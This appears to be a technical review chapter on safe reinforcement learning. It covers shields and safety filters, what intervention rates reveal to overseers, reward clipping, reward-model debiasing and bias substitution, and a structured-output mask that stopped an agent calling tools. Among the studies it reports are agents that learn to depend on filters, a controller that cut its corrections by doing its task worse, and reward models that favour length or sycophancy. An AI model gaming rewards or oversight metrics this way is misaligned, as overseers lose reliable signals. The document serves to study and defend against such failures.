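Researchers can test whether an agent trained behind a shield is safe with the shield on, or whether its policy would be safe alone. A perfect shield keeps the combined system safe whatever the agent has learned, so an experiment that leaves the shield on reveals little about the policy. Safety with the shield on may be enough for a company that will run the shield for as long as it sells the product, but a company that shields a robot in the laboratory and ships it without the shield needs a safe policy.

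### Blocking actions or replacing them

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. Their software builds a shield from a rough model of what the environment can do and a safety rule written in formal logic. The software treats safety as a game against the environment, and the shield allows only actions after which the agent can still avoid breaking the rule, even if the environment always makes the worst possible move.

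One example is a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters per second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. An agent that opens the valve at 95 liters breaks no rule at that moment, but 6 more liters could flow in before it can close the valve again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 liters.

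A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield acts afterward and replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Engineers can add a post-posed shield to an agent that is already trained, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

With a post-posed shield, the designer also has to decide what the agent learns about a rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The agent can credit the rejected action with the reward its replacement earned. The best policy may then include unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Or the agent can be punished for the rejected action, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. They concluded that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

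Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four test problems, and usually learned faster. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. These results are for the agent and shield working together.

### Taking the shield away

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested policies on their own in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. Before each crossing, the shield calculated the risk that each direction would lead to a collision in the next several steps and blocked directions whose risk exceeded a limit.

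Könighofer and colleagues trained some agents without a shield and some with a shield that blocked moves but gave no feedback about them. Others trained with an "informed" shield, which also gave a reward of −100 for each blocked move, the same as for losing a game. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training with rewards that encouraged risk-taking.

| Training | Wins with shield off | Wins with shield on |
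|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield without feedback, 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% risk limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% risk limit | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents did about equally well and never lost through a collision. With it off, the agent trained without a shield won the most games, and the agent that had received no feedback won the fewest. The no-feedback agent had never crashed in training or been penalized for heading toward a crash, so it had not learned that those moves were bad. The informed agents did better, but they still collided more often than the agent trained without a shield, which had learned from its own crashes.

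Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed agents had trouble because the penalty applied to moves that might cause a crash several steps later, not to the crash itself. The size of the penalty may also have misled them, because under the 1% limit a move with a 2% risk of collision carried the same penalty as a lost game.

Removing the shield worked much better in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), which used six small grid worlds where the agent can't fully observe its situation. In one, a rover with unreliable readings of its position and battery has to cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of power. The shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

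The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. Some had the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. The table shows the average number of safety violations across the six worlds.

| | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
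| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so the unshielded agents broke the rule in 63% of training episodes, compared with 37% after abrupt removal and about 0.5% with gradual removal. The last figure is low partly because the fading shield was still blocking many unsafe actions. But the difference after learning, 5 violations against 502, suggests that the agents had also learned to avoid those actions. As the shield faded, some unsafe actions got through, and the agent then received the bad result.

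Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that such agents "remain safe" after the shield is disabled. That claim is too strong, because the method left five violations. They acknowledge in the text that removing the shield gradually can't prevent every violation, and they recommend doing so for shields that are too cautious, where breaking the rule is "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether an agent that has lost its shield is safer than one that never had one. One likely reason is that the grid-world agents kept training after the shield was removed, while the Snake agents didn't. The grid worlds also gave rewards so rarely that unshielded agents often failed to learn the task. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it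 reached the exit after about 47 steps. Shielded agents therefore experienced success early, which mattered less in Snake, where every apple earned a reward.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues includes a benchmark of three ways to correct an agent. They used a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place despite random disturbances, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All three methods enforced the same set of safe states:

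- Replacement swapped an unsafe action for a safe one drawn at random.
- Projection swapped it for the nearest safe action.
- Masking squeezed the whole range of actions into the safe range. If actions run from −1 to 1 and only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe, a choice of 0.8 becomes 0.4.

The researchers also varied what the agent's records contained after a correction. They stored the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from its reward, the executed action, or separate records of the penalized proposal and the executed action.

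The table shows the quadrotor results for two of the algorithms. PPO assumes that its current policy chose the actions it learns from, while TD3 can also learn from actions chosen in other ways. Rewards closer to zero are better, and "corrected" is the share of steps on which the safety software changed the action.

| Method and stored action | PPO reward | PPO corrected | TD3 reward | TD3 corrected |
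|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, proposed | −0.39 | 23% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Replacement, proposed with penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.21 | 13% |
| Replacement, executed | −0.43 | 86% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Replacement, both | −0.36 | 41% | −0.21 | 6% |
| Projection, proposed | −0.31 | 47% | −0.25 | 26% |
| Projection, proposed with penalty | −0.33 | 44% | −0.22 | 26% |
| Projection, executed | −0.44 | 68% | −0.21 | 28% |
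| Projection, both | −0.39 | 57% | −0.21 | 28% |
| Masking, proposed | −0.43 | – | −0.16 | – |
| No safety software | −0.86 | – | −0.90 | – |

None of the corrected agents broke the safety rule, while both algorithms broke it almost constantly without the software. The contents of the records affected PPO much more than TD3. When the records held randomly chosen replacements, which PPO's own policy might hardly ever have picked, the software had to correct 86% of its actions. Storing PPO's proposed actions instead reduced this to 23%, and adding a penalty reduced it to 10%.

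Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking, and penalizing corrections worked best for both replacement and projection. But the ranking varied by algorithm, and masking was the best method in the table for TD3 and one of the worst for PPO. The results also come from only two simple balancing tasks, which are a narrow basis for choosing a method for a car or a factory robot.

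Projection probably has high correction rates because it picks the nearest safe action, which lies on the edge of the safe set. A random replacement usually lies farther inside. Krasowski and colleagues found that choosing an action on the edge often leaves the agent with fewer safe actions at the next step, so another correction soon follows. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the edge instead.

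### Learning to depend on the filter

Penalties reduce corrections, but they may not make the policy safe without the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the quadrotor had to cut the ends short to stay inside. The filter simulated the effects of each proposed action over the next 20 steps and made the smallest correction that kept the quadrotor safe.

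The researchers trained some agents normally, without the filter. Others trained with the filter on, started every episode from a state where the filter could keep them safe, and received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The researchers then tested all the agents with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250, and the reported returns exclude the penalties.

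| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Ordinary, with a small penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filtered, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filtered, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filtered, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filtered, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agent with a penalty weight of 1 performed best with the filter but lost 85% of its return without it, because it had learned to rely on the filter to correct its mistakes in flying the drone. A weight of 10 removed this dependence on average and reduced the filtered return by less than 2%, although results without the filter varied much more from flight to flight.

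Even that agent broke the limits once the filter was off, as did every other policy in the experiment, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. A good return without the filter is therefore not evidence of safety, especially in this task, where following the figure more closely means leaving the permitted area. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn against removing the filter even when training has penalized corrections.

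They had assumed from the start that the filter would stay on, and under that assumption filtered training worked well. Violations occurred on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% in ordinary training. Filtered training also reduced "chattering", in which a controller keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps stopping it, making the flight jerky. On a real drone with the filter on, filtered training raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1 out of a possible 375. But ordinary training with a penalty for violations reached 311.7, so most of that gain didn't require a filter during training.

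### Robots that keep the same filter

By 2026, some robotics researchers had made the filter a permanent part of their designs. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game on a 5.2-by-3-meter field. A robot wins by reaching its touchdown line and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

A filter first learns to keep the robot safe against an opponent that tries to make it fail. The robot's policy then learns to win with that filter in place, and the same filter stays on during play. The policy can therefore concentrate on tactics and learn how the filter will change its moves.

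Wu and colleagues extend the single-agent optimality proof described earlier to two players. They prove that if both players keep to safe moves, a perfect filter doesn't make a robot easy to beat, even if its opponent tries to exploit its caution. Suppose two filtered players have reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If one could gain by switching to another safe strategy, it could propose that strategy's moves to its filter. A perfect filter never changes a safe move, so the player would gain in the filtered game too, which contradicts the equilibrium.

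The theorem doesn't guarantee that these robots are hard to exploit, because the real filter is a learned approximation and a real opponent may be reckless. The experiments give more direct evidence. In simulation, with 3,900 games per pairing, the filtered robots had the highest win rate against eight other methods for training safe agents. They were also the hardest to exploit, as measured by how well each method's toughest opponent in the tests did against it, although a stronger opponent might still find a weakness. On real hardware, a filtered robot feinted past a human player to score. A robot trained by ending each episode at the first violation ran off the field while turning, and another fell while chasing the human.

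Zhang and colleagues' humanoid robot, described earlier, also trained and operated with the same learned filter, and both studies support the safety of the combined system. Because the policy depends on the filter, designers who choose this approach need to treat a filter failure as a failure of the whole robot. They also need to test the robot again if they replace the filter, because the policy has adapted to the old filter's corrections.

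### Reading the intervention rate

An overseer would naturally watch the intervention rate, the share of steps on which a shield changes the action. Krasowski and colleagues report that a lower rate often goes with a higher reward, but their own results include exceptions. When PPO's records held the proposed action, projection corrected twice as many steps as replacement did and still got a higher reward.

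A high rate means the policy often proposes actions that the system doesn't take, so removing the shield will probably change the system's behavior a lot. The change might not be dangerous, because a cautious shield also blocks actions that would almost certainly have been safe. In one of Carr and colleagues' grid worlds, the blocked moves had only a very small chance of causing a collision, and unshielded agents earned about as much as shielded ones.

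A low correction rate can also be misleading. Suppose a shield corrects 1% of steps, each correction prevents a crash, and an episode lasts 200 steps. If the corrections occur independently, about 87% of episodes contain at least one, so the policy would crash in most episodes without the shield.

If the correction rate is exactly zero over a set of episodes, those episodes would have gone the same way without the shield. That is good evidence about the policy, but only for the situations that came up in them. A zero rate also doesn't mean that the agent is doing its job. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiment, the building controller brought its corrections down to zero partly by performing its task less well.

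Masking leaves no rejected proposals to count, so Krasowski and colleagues measured the size of the safe range relative to its size when the quadrotor hovered steadily. This ratio shows how restricted the agent was, but not whether it would have chosen an unsafe action without the mask. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, the software can log the feasible mass, which is the probability the policy assigned to allowed actions before masking. A low value means that the policy would probably have picked a forbidden action.

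An overseer who may have to run the system without its shield also needs to test it with the shield off, preferably in simulation. The large differences among the Snake agents, and among the drone agents, appeared only when the researchers turned the protection off.

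## Experiments on clipped and corrected rewards

A shield changes an agent's actions. Developers can also repair the reward, which changes the behavior that training favors even when no shield changes the agent's actions. The earliest large experiments on this used video games, where researchers could use the game's own score to judge whether the repaired reward led to good play.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

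In 2015, researchers at DeepMind trained a Q-learning system called DQN to play dozens of Atari 2600 games, using the same settings for every game. Scores vary widely in scale between games. Winning a point in Pong earns 1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger learning updates, so settings that work for one game can make learning unstable or very slow in another. The researchers therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

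Clipping rewards can reverse the ranking of two strategies. Suppose one strategy earns a reward of 10 every ten steps and another earns a reward of 1 every two steps. Over 100 steps, the first earns 100 and the second earns 50. With rewards clipped at 1, the first earns only 10 and the second still earns 50, so training favors the worse strategy. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent trained this way learns to score often rather than highly. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where no reward exceeds 1.

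Their alternative, Pop-Art, rescales the numbers that the network learns to predict. Each of these targets is a reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Pop-Art keeps running estimates of the targets' mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trains the network to predict

(target − μ) / σ.

Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back into game points, stay the same. Unlike clipping, rescaling is reversible, so a reward of 10 remains larger than a reward of 1.

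Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 games, using an improved version of DQN. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of them. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the median difference was only 0.4% in Pop-Art's favor, but scores on individual games differed a lot.

| Game | Effect of replacing clipping with Pop-Art |
|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | The agent hunted ghosts, which clipping had made worth no more than pellets, and its score rose |
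| Time Pilot | The agent shot the mothership to reach the next level, instead of shooting at anything that moved, and its score fell |
| Centipede, Gopher | The score rose dramatically |
| Frostbite | The score rose from less than half the human level to near it |
| Video Pinball, Star Gunner | The score fell substantially |

In Time Pilot, the agent with the true rewards looked more skillful but earned fewer points in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.99, it mostly ignored rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. The clipped agent discounted future rewards just as heavily, but its safer strategy happened to earn more over a longer period. A distorted reward can therefore improve results by compensating for another flaw in the system.

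Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm and eight runs per game. Agents with neither clipping nor Pop-Art learned very poorly. Pop-Art recovered much of the loss, but clipping still had a significant advantage on the median game. Centipede was again an exception, because the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy. Hessel and colleagues suggest that frequent scoring is a good goal in many Atari games.

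In a further test on 28 simulated control tasks, an agent with Pop-Art and several other adaptive components did much better than one with the usual Atari settings. All the rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping would leave them unchanged, and the result isn't evidence that clipping does harm. The Atari results are better evidence, because they show that clipping changes the objective in many games and that its effect on the score depends on how closely frequent scoring matches high scoring.

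### Subtracting a bias from a reward model

Language models have no game score to use as a reward, so developers often train them on rewards from a reward model. The reward model may have learned to give higher scores to features that often accompany good answers, such as length or a confident tone. The language model can then get higher rewards by writing longer answers that are no better.

One repair subtracts a penalty from the reward:

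corrected reward = original reward − *g* × length.

A developer can choose *g* by hand or estimate it with a regression that predicts the reward from length and other features in a sample of responses. If *g* is the regression's coefficient for length, repeating the regression on the same sample with the corrected reward gives a length coefficient of zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

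The other repair works inside the reward model. Before it outputs a score, the model represents the response as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a bias from this list as follows:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as a short and a long correct answer to the same question.
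2. Average the hidden states of the long answers, subtract the average for the short ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p**.
3. For each new response with hidden state **h**, compute **h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**.
4. Calculate the reward from the new hidden state.

With α set to 1, step 3 is a projection that returns the closest hidden state with no component along **p**. For example, if **h** is (3, 4) and **p** is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Setting α to 0.5 removes only half the component and gives (1.5, 4). The method needs no retraining and only a modest number of labeled examples.

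### Which biases a projection can remove

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent and among the strongest available, and found that projection at least partly corrected three kinds of bias.

The length experiment compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of a correct answer, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. The oldest model strongly favored long answers, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated their training data to remove a preference for length, and this earlier repair probably caused the opposite bias. Projection narrowed the gap both for models that favored long answers and for those that penalized them.

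The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Projection reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Afterwards, the models still gave higher scores to direct answers on questions they ranked correctly, and gave higher scores to hedged answers on those they got wrong. Reward models also gave higher scores to answers in certain list positions, and projection reduced this bias in three of the five.

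The right strength varies by model. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers. They then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it chose the correct answer, where a higher correlation is better.

| | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
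| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

A full projection doubled the correlation for the first model but cut it by more than half for the other two. In those two, the directions associated with confidence evidently contained useful information as well as bias.

Together, the length, position and uncertainty corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no meaningful loss, using a margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous, about the gap between first and fifth place on the test's leaderboard, but the measured drop is small.

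Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, was much harder to remove. The test added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own. The models preferred the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time when it was wrong, and between 60% and nearly 100% of the time when it was right. Projection couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

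This is probably because agreeing with a user who is right is also the correct answer, so the reward model's internal signals for agreement and correctness overlap. Researchers can separate length from correctness in their examples because a writer can make an answer longer without making it less correct. A good correction for sycophancy would have to depend on whether the user is right, but projection subtracts the same direction in every case.

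### How one bias can replace another

Even a bias that is easy to remove may be linked to others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers train a language model on a corrected reward. Standard training keeps the new model close to the original, or base, model. In the ideal case, the probability of a response *y* becomes proportional to

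base(*y*) × e^(reward(*y*)/β),

where a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model. The result therefore depends on which features tend to occur together in the base model's responses, as well as on the reward.

The paper uses a simple model in which features follow a normal distribution. For example, suppose a reward adds up a response's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, while the developers want only quality. In the base model's responses, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because hedging adds words, and of 0.3 with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With β equal to 1, training raises the average of each feature by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, counting its correlation with itself as 1.

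| Change from base model | Length rewarded | Length removed from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Quality | +1.3 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. Long answers tended to be hedged, so rewarding length had partly offset the reward for confidence. Quality improves less than before because longer answers also tended to be better.

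This harmful kind of substitution therefore requires the removed feature to be correlated with another unwanted feature in the base model's responses and to carry some information about quality. Developers can easily miss the problem if they test the corrected reward only on a fixed set of responses. In the example, a regression on such a set would give length a coefficient of 0 and leave the coefficient for confidence at 1, as the developers intended.

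Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better score on the same fixed test set wouldn't help predict the outcome of training. They construct four base models that differ only in how their features are correlated. The reward model, the correction and the test set are identical, so every score calculated from that set is identical too, even one that uses the true reward. Yet training has a different result with each base model: a clean success, an improvement that also shifts another bias, a substitution, and a loss of quality with no shift in other biases. The proof assumes that the test responses don't come from the base model. If they do and β is known, an evaluator can reweight them to predict the outcome, though this is unreliable when training favors responses that the base model rarely produces.

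Their definition of substitution counts any shift in another unwanted feature, even a reduction, which is broader than the name suggests. In the case they label as substitution in the proof, the second unwanted feature becomes less pronounced after the correction. An evaluator who wants to know whether a correction has made another feature worse therefore needs to check the direction of the shift as well as its size.

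### Length penalties in practice

To test for substitution in a real language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the projection experiments. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response, and did four training runs for each penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
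|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct on TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the base model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

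It is less clear that the overconfidence and the loss of accuracy came from removing a bias. The researchers set the penalty by hand instead of matching it to the reward model's preference for length. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already penalized long answers to mathematics problems, so the penalty may have added a bias against long answers instead of removing a bias toward them. Hedges also make an answer longer, so the penalty directly encourages the model to drop them. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model overconfident and less accurate, but it doesn't show what a correction matched to the reward model's bias would have done.

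It also shows that penalizing one bias doesn't always increase another that is correlated with it. In the training experiment, a length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy, though an increase might have been expected because sycophantic replies can be shorter. In a separate study of eight language models' replies to people who had behaved badly in a personal conflict, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

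Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that fits a curve to reward as a function of response length across many prompts, then subtracts that curve from the reward. They applied it to five reward models and used each to choose the best of several responses to a prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the prompts. But a reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. For three of them, this bias was larger than the original one.

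The pooled figure is misleading because it also includes differences between prompts. Some questions need longer answers, and the average reward varies between questions for reasons unrelated to a preference for length. After the correction, two reward models chose worse responses on AlpacaEval and two chose better ones, while accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

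### Rewards with readable weights

These corrections are difficult partly because a reward model's preferences are hidden among billions of parameters. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria. The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the researchers fit the weights to best predict which responses a model prefers when it follows the constitution.

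Anyone can then read the weights. For the Gemma model, the fit gave sycophancy a positive weight, so the reward encouraged behavior that the constitution explicitly discourages. Gaebler and colleagues replaced this weight with a penalty. They then asked the trained models to rate pieces of writing and mathematics after the user said they liked or disliked the piece. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models tested, including for a type of text left out of training.

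This may have worked where projection failed because the criterion measures sycophancy more precisely. The grader compares a response with new ones written without the user's opinion in the prompt. If the model gives the same assessment either way, agreeing with the user doesn't count as sycophancy. The comparison takes extra computation, and it succeeded here on only one kind of task. A smaller difference between ratings also doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate.

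Another version restricts the fit so that it can't give a desirable behavior a negative weight or an undesirable one a positive weight. The valid set contains all the combinations of weights that meet this restriction. The preference data still determine how much each criterion matters. The results were similar to those without the restriction.

The restriction can't prevent every substitution. If the preference data favor flattering answers and the fit can't reward sycophancy, it may instead give more weight to a permitted criterion that often accompanies flattery, such as warmth. Readable weights make this shift easier to notice, but only if the rubric has a criterion for the substituted trait.

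A test with deliberately biased data suggests that the choice of criteria can matter more than restrictions on the signs of their weights. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of the bias, while those trained with the weighted criteria changed little. The weighted criteria worked as well without sign restrictions as with them. The rubric had a criterion about whether people were treated differently by gender, but none about which gender benefited, so the fit had no direct way to reward stereotypes.

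These experiments optimized the reward only fairly weakly. The researchers used it to select the highest-scoring response from a fixed set, then trained the model to imitate the selected responses. The experiments don't show whether a model that generates new responses throughout training would find ways to earn a high score without behaving well.

### Telling removal from substitution

The best evidence that debiasing improves reward models comes from Fein and colleagues, who had each reward model choose from 64 responses to a prompt, before and after projection removed the length direction. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. After the projection, four of the five models chose better responses by a measure that adjusts for length, and average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. These gains are modest,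 but they appeared in the responses the models selected, not just in their scores on a fixed test. The tests didn't measure whether the selected responses were more confident or more sycophantic.

The evidence for harmful substitution is a proof that it can happen and one training experiment with a penalty set by hand. Neither shows how common it is. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, either in the original work or in the retest. Twelve others reported better quality after training or selection but didn't measure enough other biases to rule out a shift to another bias. The remaining 13 didn't measure quality at that stage. A carefully matched correction for length probably improves a reward model, but most published evaluations can't show whether it also made another bias worse.

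A developer can test whether a reward correction works by training two models from the same base model, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, or by using each reward to select from many responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses, along with correctness, and repeating the test with a second base model from a different family. The correction has worked if correctness improves and the other biases stay the same, but it has only replaced one bias with another if a different bias grows and correctness doesn't improve.

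If correctness falls while the other biases stay the same, trying the correction at several strengths can show why. A weaker correction will restore correctness if the original was too strong. If it doesn't, the removed feature probably carried real information about quality. The developer also needs to compare the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. Halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling β, so a correction that shrinks the rewards can seem to reduce several biases only because the model stays closer to the base model.

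## Reports from deployed systems

A company usually runs one version of a product, so its report of a failed repair has no comparison to establish the cause. The report also can't show how common the failure is in other products. The most useful reports from 2026 therefore describe both an incident and a follow-up experiment.

### An agent that stopped using its tools

The Chinese company Focus Technology built an agent to analyze inquiries from foreign buyers. The agent was supposed to search for information about the buyer and the product, then write its analysis as a JSON object. It returned the object but never searched. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) report in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that the agent called its tools when they switched off the JSON schema and changed nothing else.

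They then gave seven models an inquiry about 2,000 reels of LED lights, five times under each of three conditions. With tools and no schema, every model called a tool every time. With a schema and no tools, nearly all outputs were valid. With both, GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model, still called tools every time, while the six open models never did. More than 200 further queries to one of the open models, covering other companies and markets, gave the same result.

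Shortening the schema to three fields or fewer didn't fix the problem. Neither did using the setting meant to force a tool call, or training a model on 6,000 more examples.

To check that the server wasn't simply losing the calls, Li and colleagues recorded the raw output, which contained none. They then followed the schema through the source code of SGLang, an open program for running language models:

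1. The server receives the schema with the request and passes it to XGrammar, the masking library that Chavan tested.
2. XGrammar compiles the schema into a set of states, each with its own list of legal tokens.
3. At every step, the server masks all the other tokens.
4. Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that begins with a left angle bracket. The output has to begin with a curly brace, so the mask blocks the tag and the model can't start a call.

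An angle bracket can occur in valid JSON only inside quotation marks, and by then the model is already filling in a field. Li and colleagues write that it can't occur at all. More training didn't help because training changes the model's scores, which the mask then overrides. The constraint was unsound in the sense of the earlier proof, because the correct next step was a tool call and the valid set contained no tool calls.

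SGLang did not warn that it was blocking anything. With the same prompt and no mask, the models always called a tool, so they probably gave an opening brace very little probability. If so, logging the feasible mass would have revealed the problem at the first token.

The finished objects contained much weaker clues. GPT-OSS-20B tended to leave fields empty, which a person might notice. Qwen3.5-122B wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" as the buyer's background. Other outputs contained fluent analysis with no source, much like the invented answers in PhantomFill's required fields. All three kinds of output can pass a format check.

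Part of the explanation is still a hypothesis. Li and colleagues suggest that a model required to both follow a schema and call tools may give the schema priority, which they call "Constraint Priority Inversion". Their main evidence is that some outputs set "need_search" to true although no search followed, but a model that the mask kept from searching could produce the same output. They also argue at one point that the cause lies mainly in the models, because a second program, vLLM, gave the same result as SGLang. The mask explains that agreement equally well, since both programs used XGrammar. A better test would be to put the schema in the prompt without enforcing it, because the mask couldn't then cause any remaining loss of tool calls.

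Li and colleagues inspected the masks only for the Qwen tool-call format in SGLang. They didn't trace the cause for each of the other open models, though it is likely the same. They also can't say why GPT-5.4-mini was unaffected, because OpenAI's software isn't public. It may allow tool calls alongside the schema.

They fix this by running the model twice. The model can call tools in the first pass, without a schema, and then gets the tool results and the schema in the second pass, where it can't call tools. In their production tests, this raised the share of sessions with a tool call from 0% to 100%, and all the outputs were still valid. It takes an extra model call, but the single-pass version had never completed the task.

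### Tests of commercial services

Developers who use a commercial structured-output service can't read its source code, so they have to test it from outside. *ExtractBench* tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic this way, all released in 2025. Each model extracted information from 35 PDF documents, once with the schema in the prompt and once with the provider's structured-output mode.

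The share of valid outputs fell from 51% with the schema in the prompt to 37% in structured mode, which is meant to guarantee validity. Most of the drop came from résumés. With the schema in the prompt, 26 of 42 résumé outputs were valid, but in structured mode none were, because all three providers rejected the schema. Providers support only part of the JSON Schema language and may refuse a schema that is too large or too deeply nested.

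The table counts the fields that the six models extracted correctly. The figures for structured mode are sums of the paper's results for each model. The paper prints much lower totals for research papers (about 85) and sports results (about 26), but its overall score for each model matches the higher figures.

| Documents | Fields to extract | Correct, schema in prompt | Correct, structured mode |
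|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 780 | 439 | 423 |
| Research papers | 576 | 120 | 141 |
| Sports results | 360 | 45 | 44 |
| Résumés | 1,302 | 240 | 0 |
| Company financial reports | 15,498 | 0 | 0 |

By this count, the total excluding résumés barely changed, from 604 to 608, but the results for individual models changed a lot. On research papers, the two OpenAI models went from 6 correct fields to 80, while the two Claude models went from 63 to 0. The financial reports needed a schema with 369 fields, and no model produced a valid output for them in either mode.

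A rejected schema is easy to notice because the service returns an error. A loss of accuracy with accepted schemas would be more worrying, and *ExtractBench* reports one. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. The paper suggests that keeping track of the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document, but this seems unlikely because separate software keeps track of the grammar. With only ten credit agreements, two failed outputs would be enough to cause a drop of this size. Scores for the other three models that could read these documents changed by at most four percentage points.

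The test also changed two things at once, because structured mode both enforced the schema and moved it out of the prompt. As the experiments with matched prompts showed, such a comparison can't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the prompt. Developers can still use the results to predict what switching modes will do in those services, at least until the providers change them.

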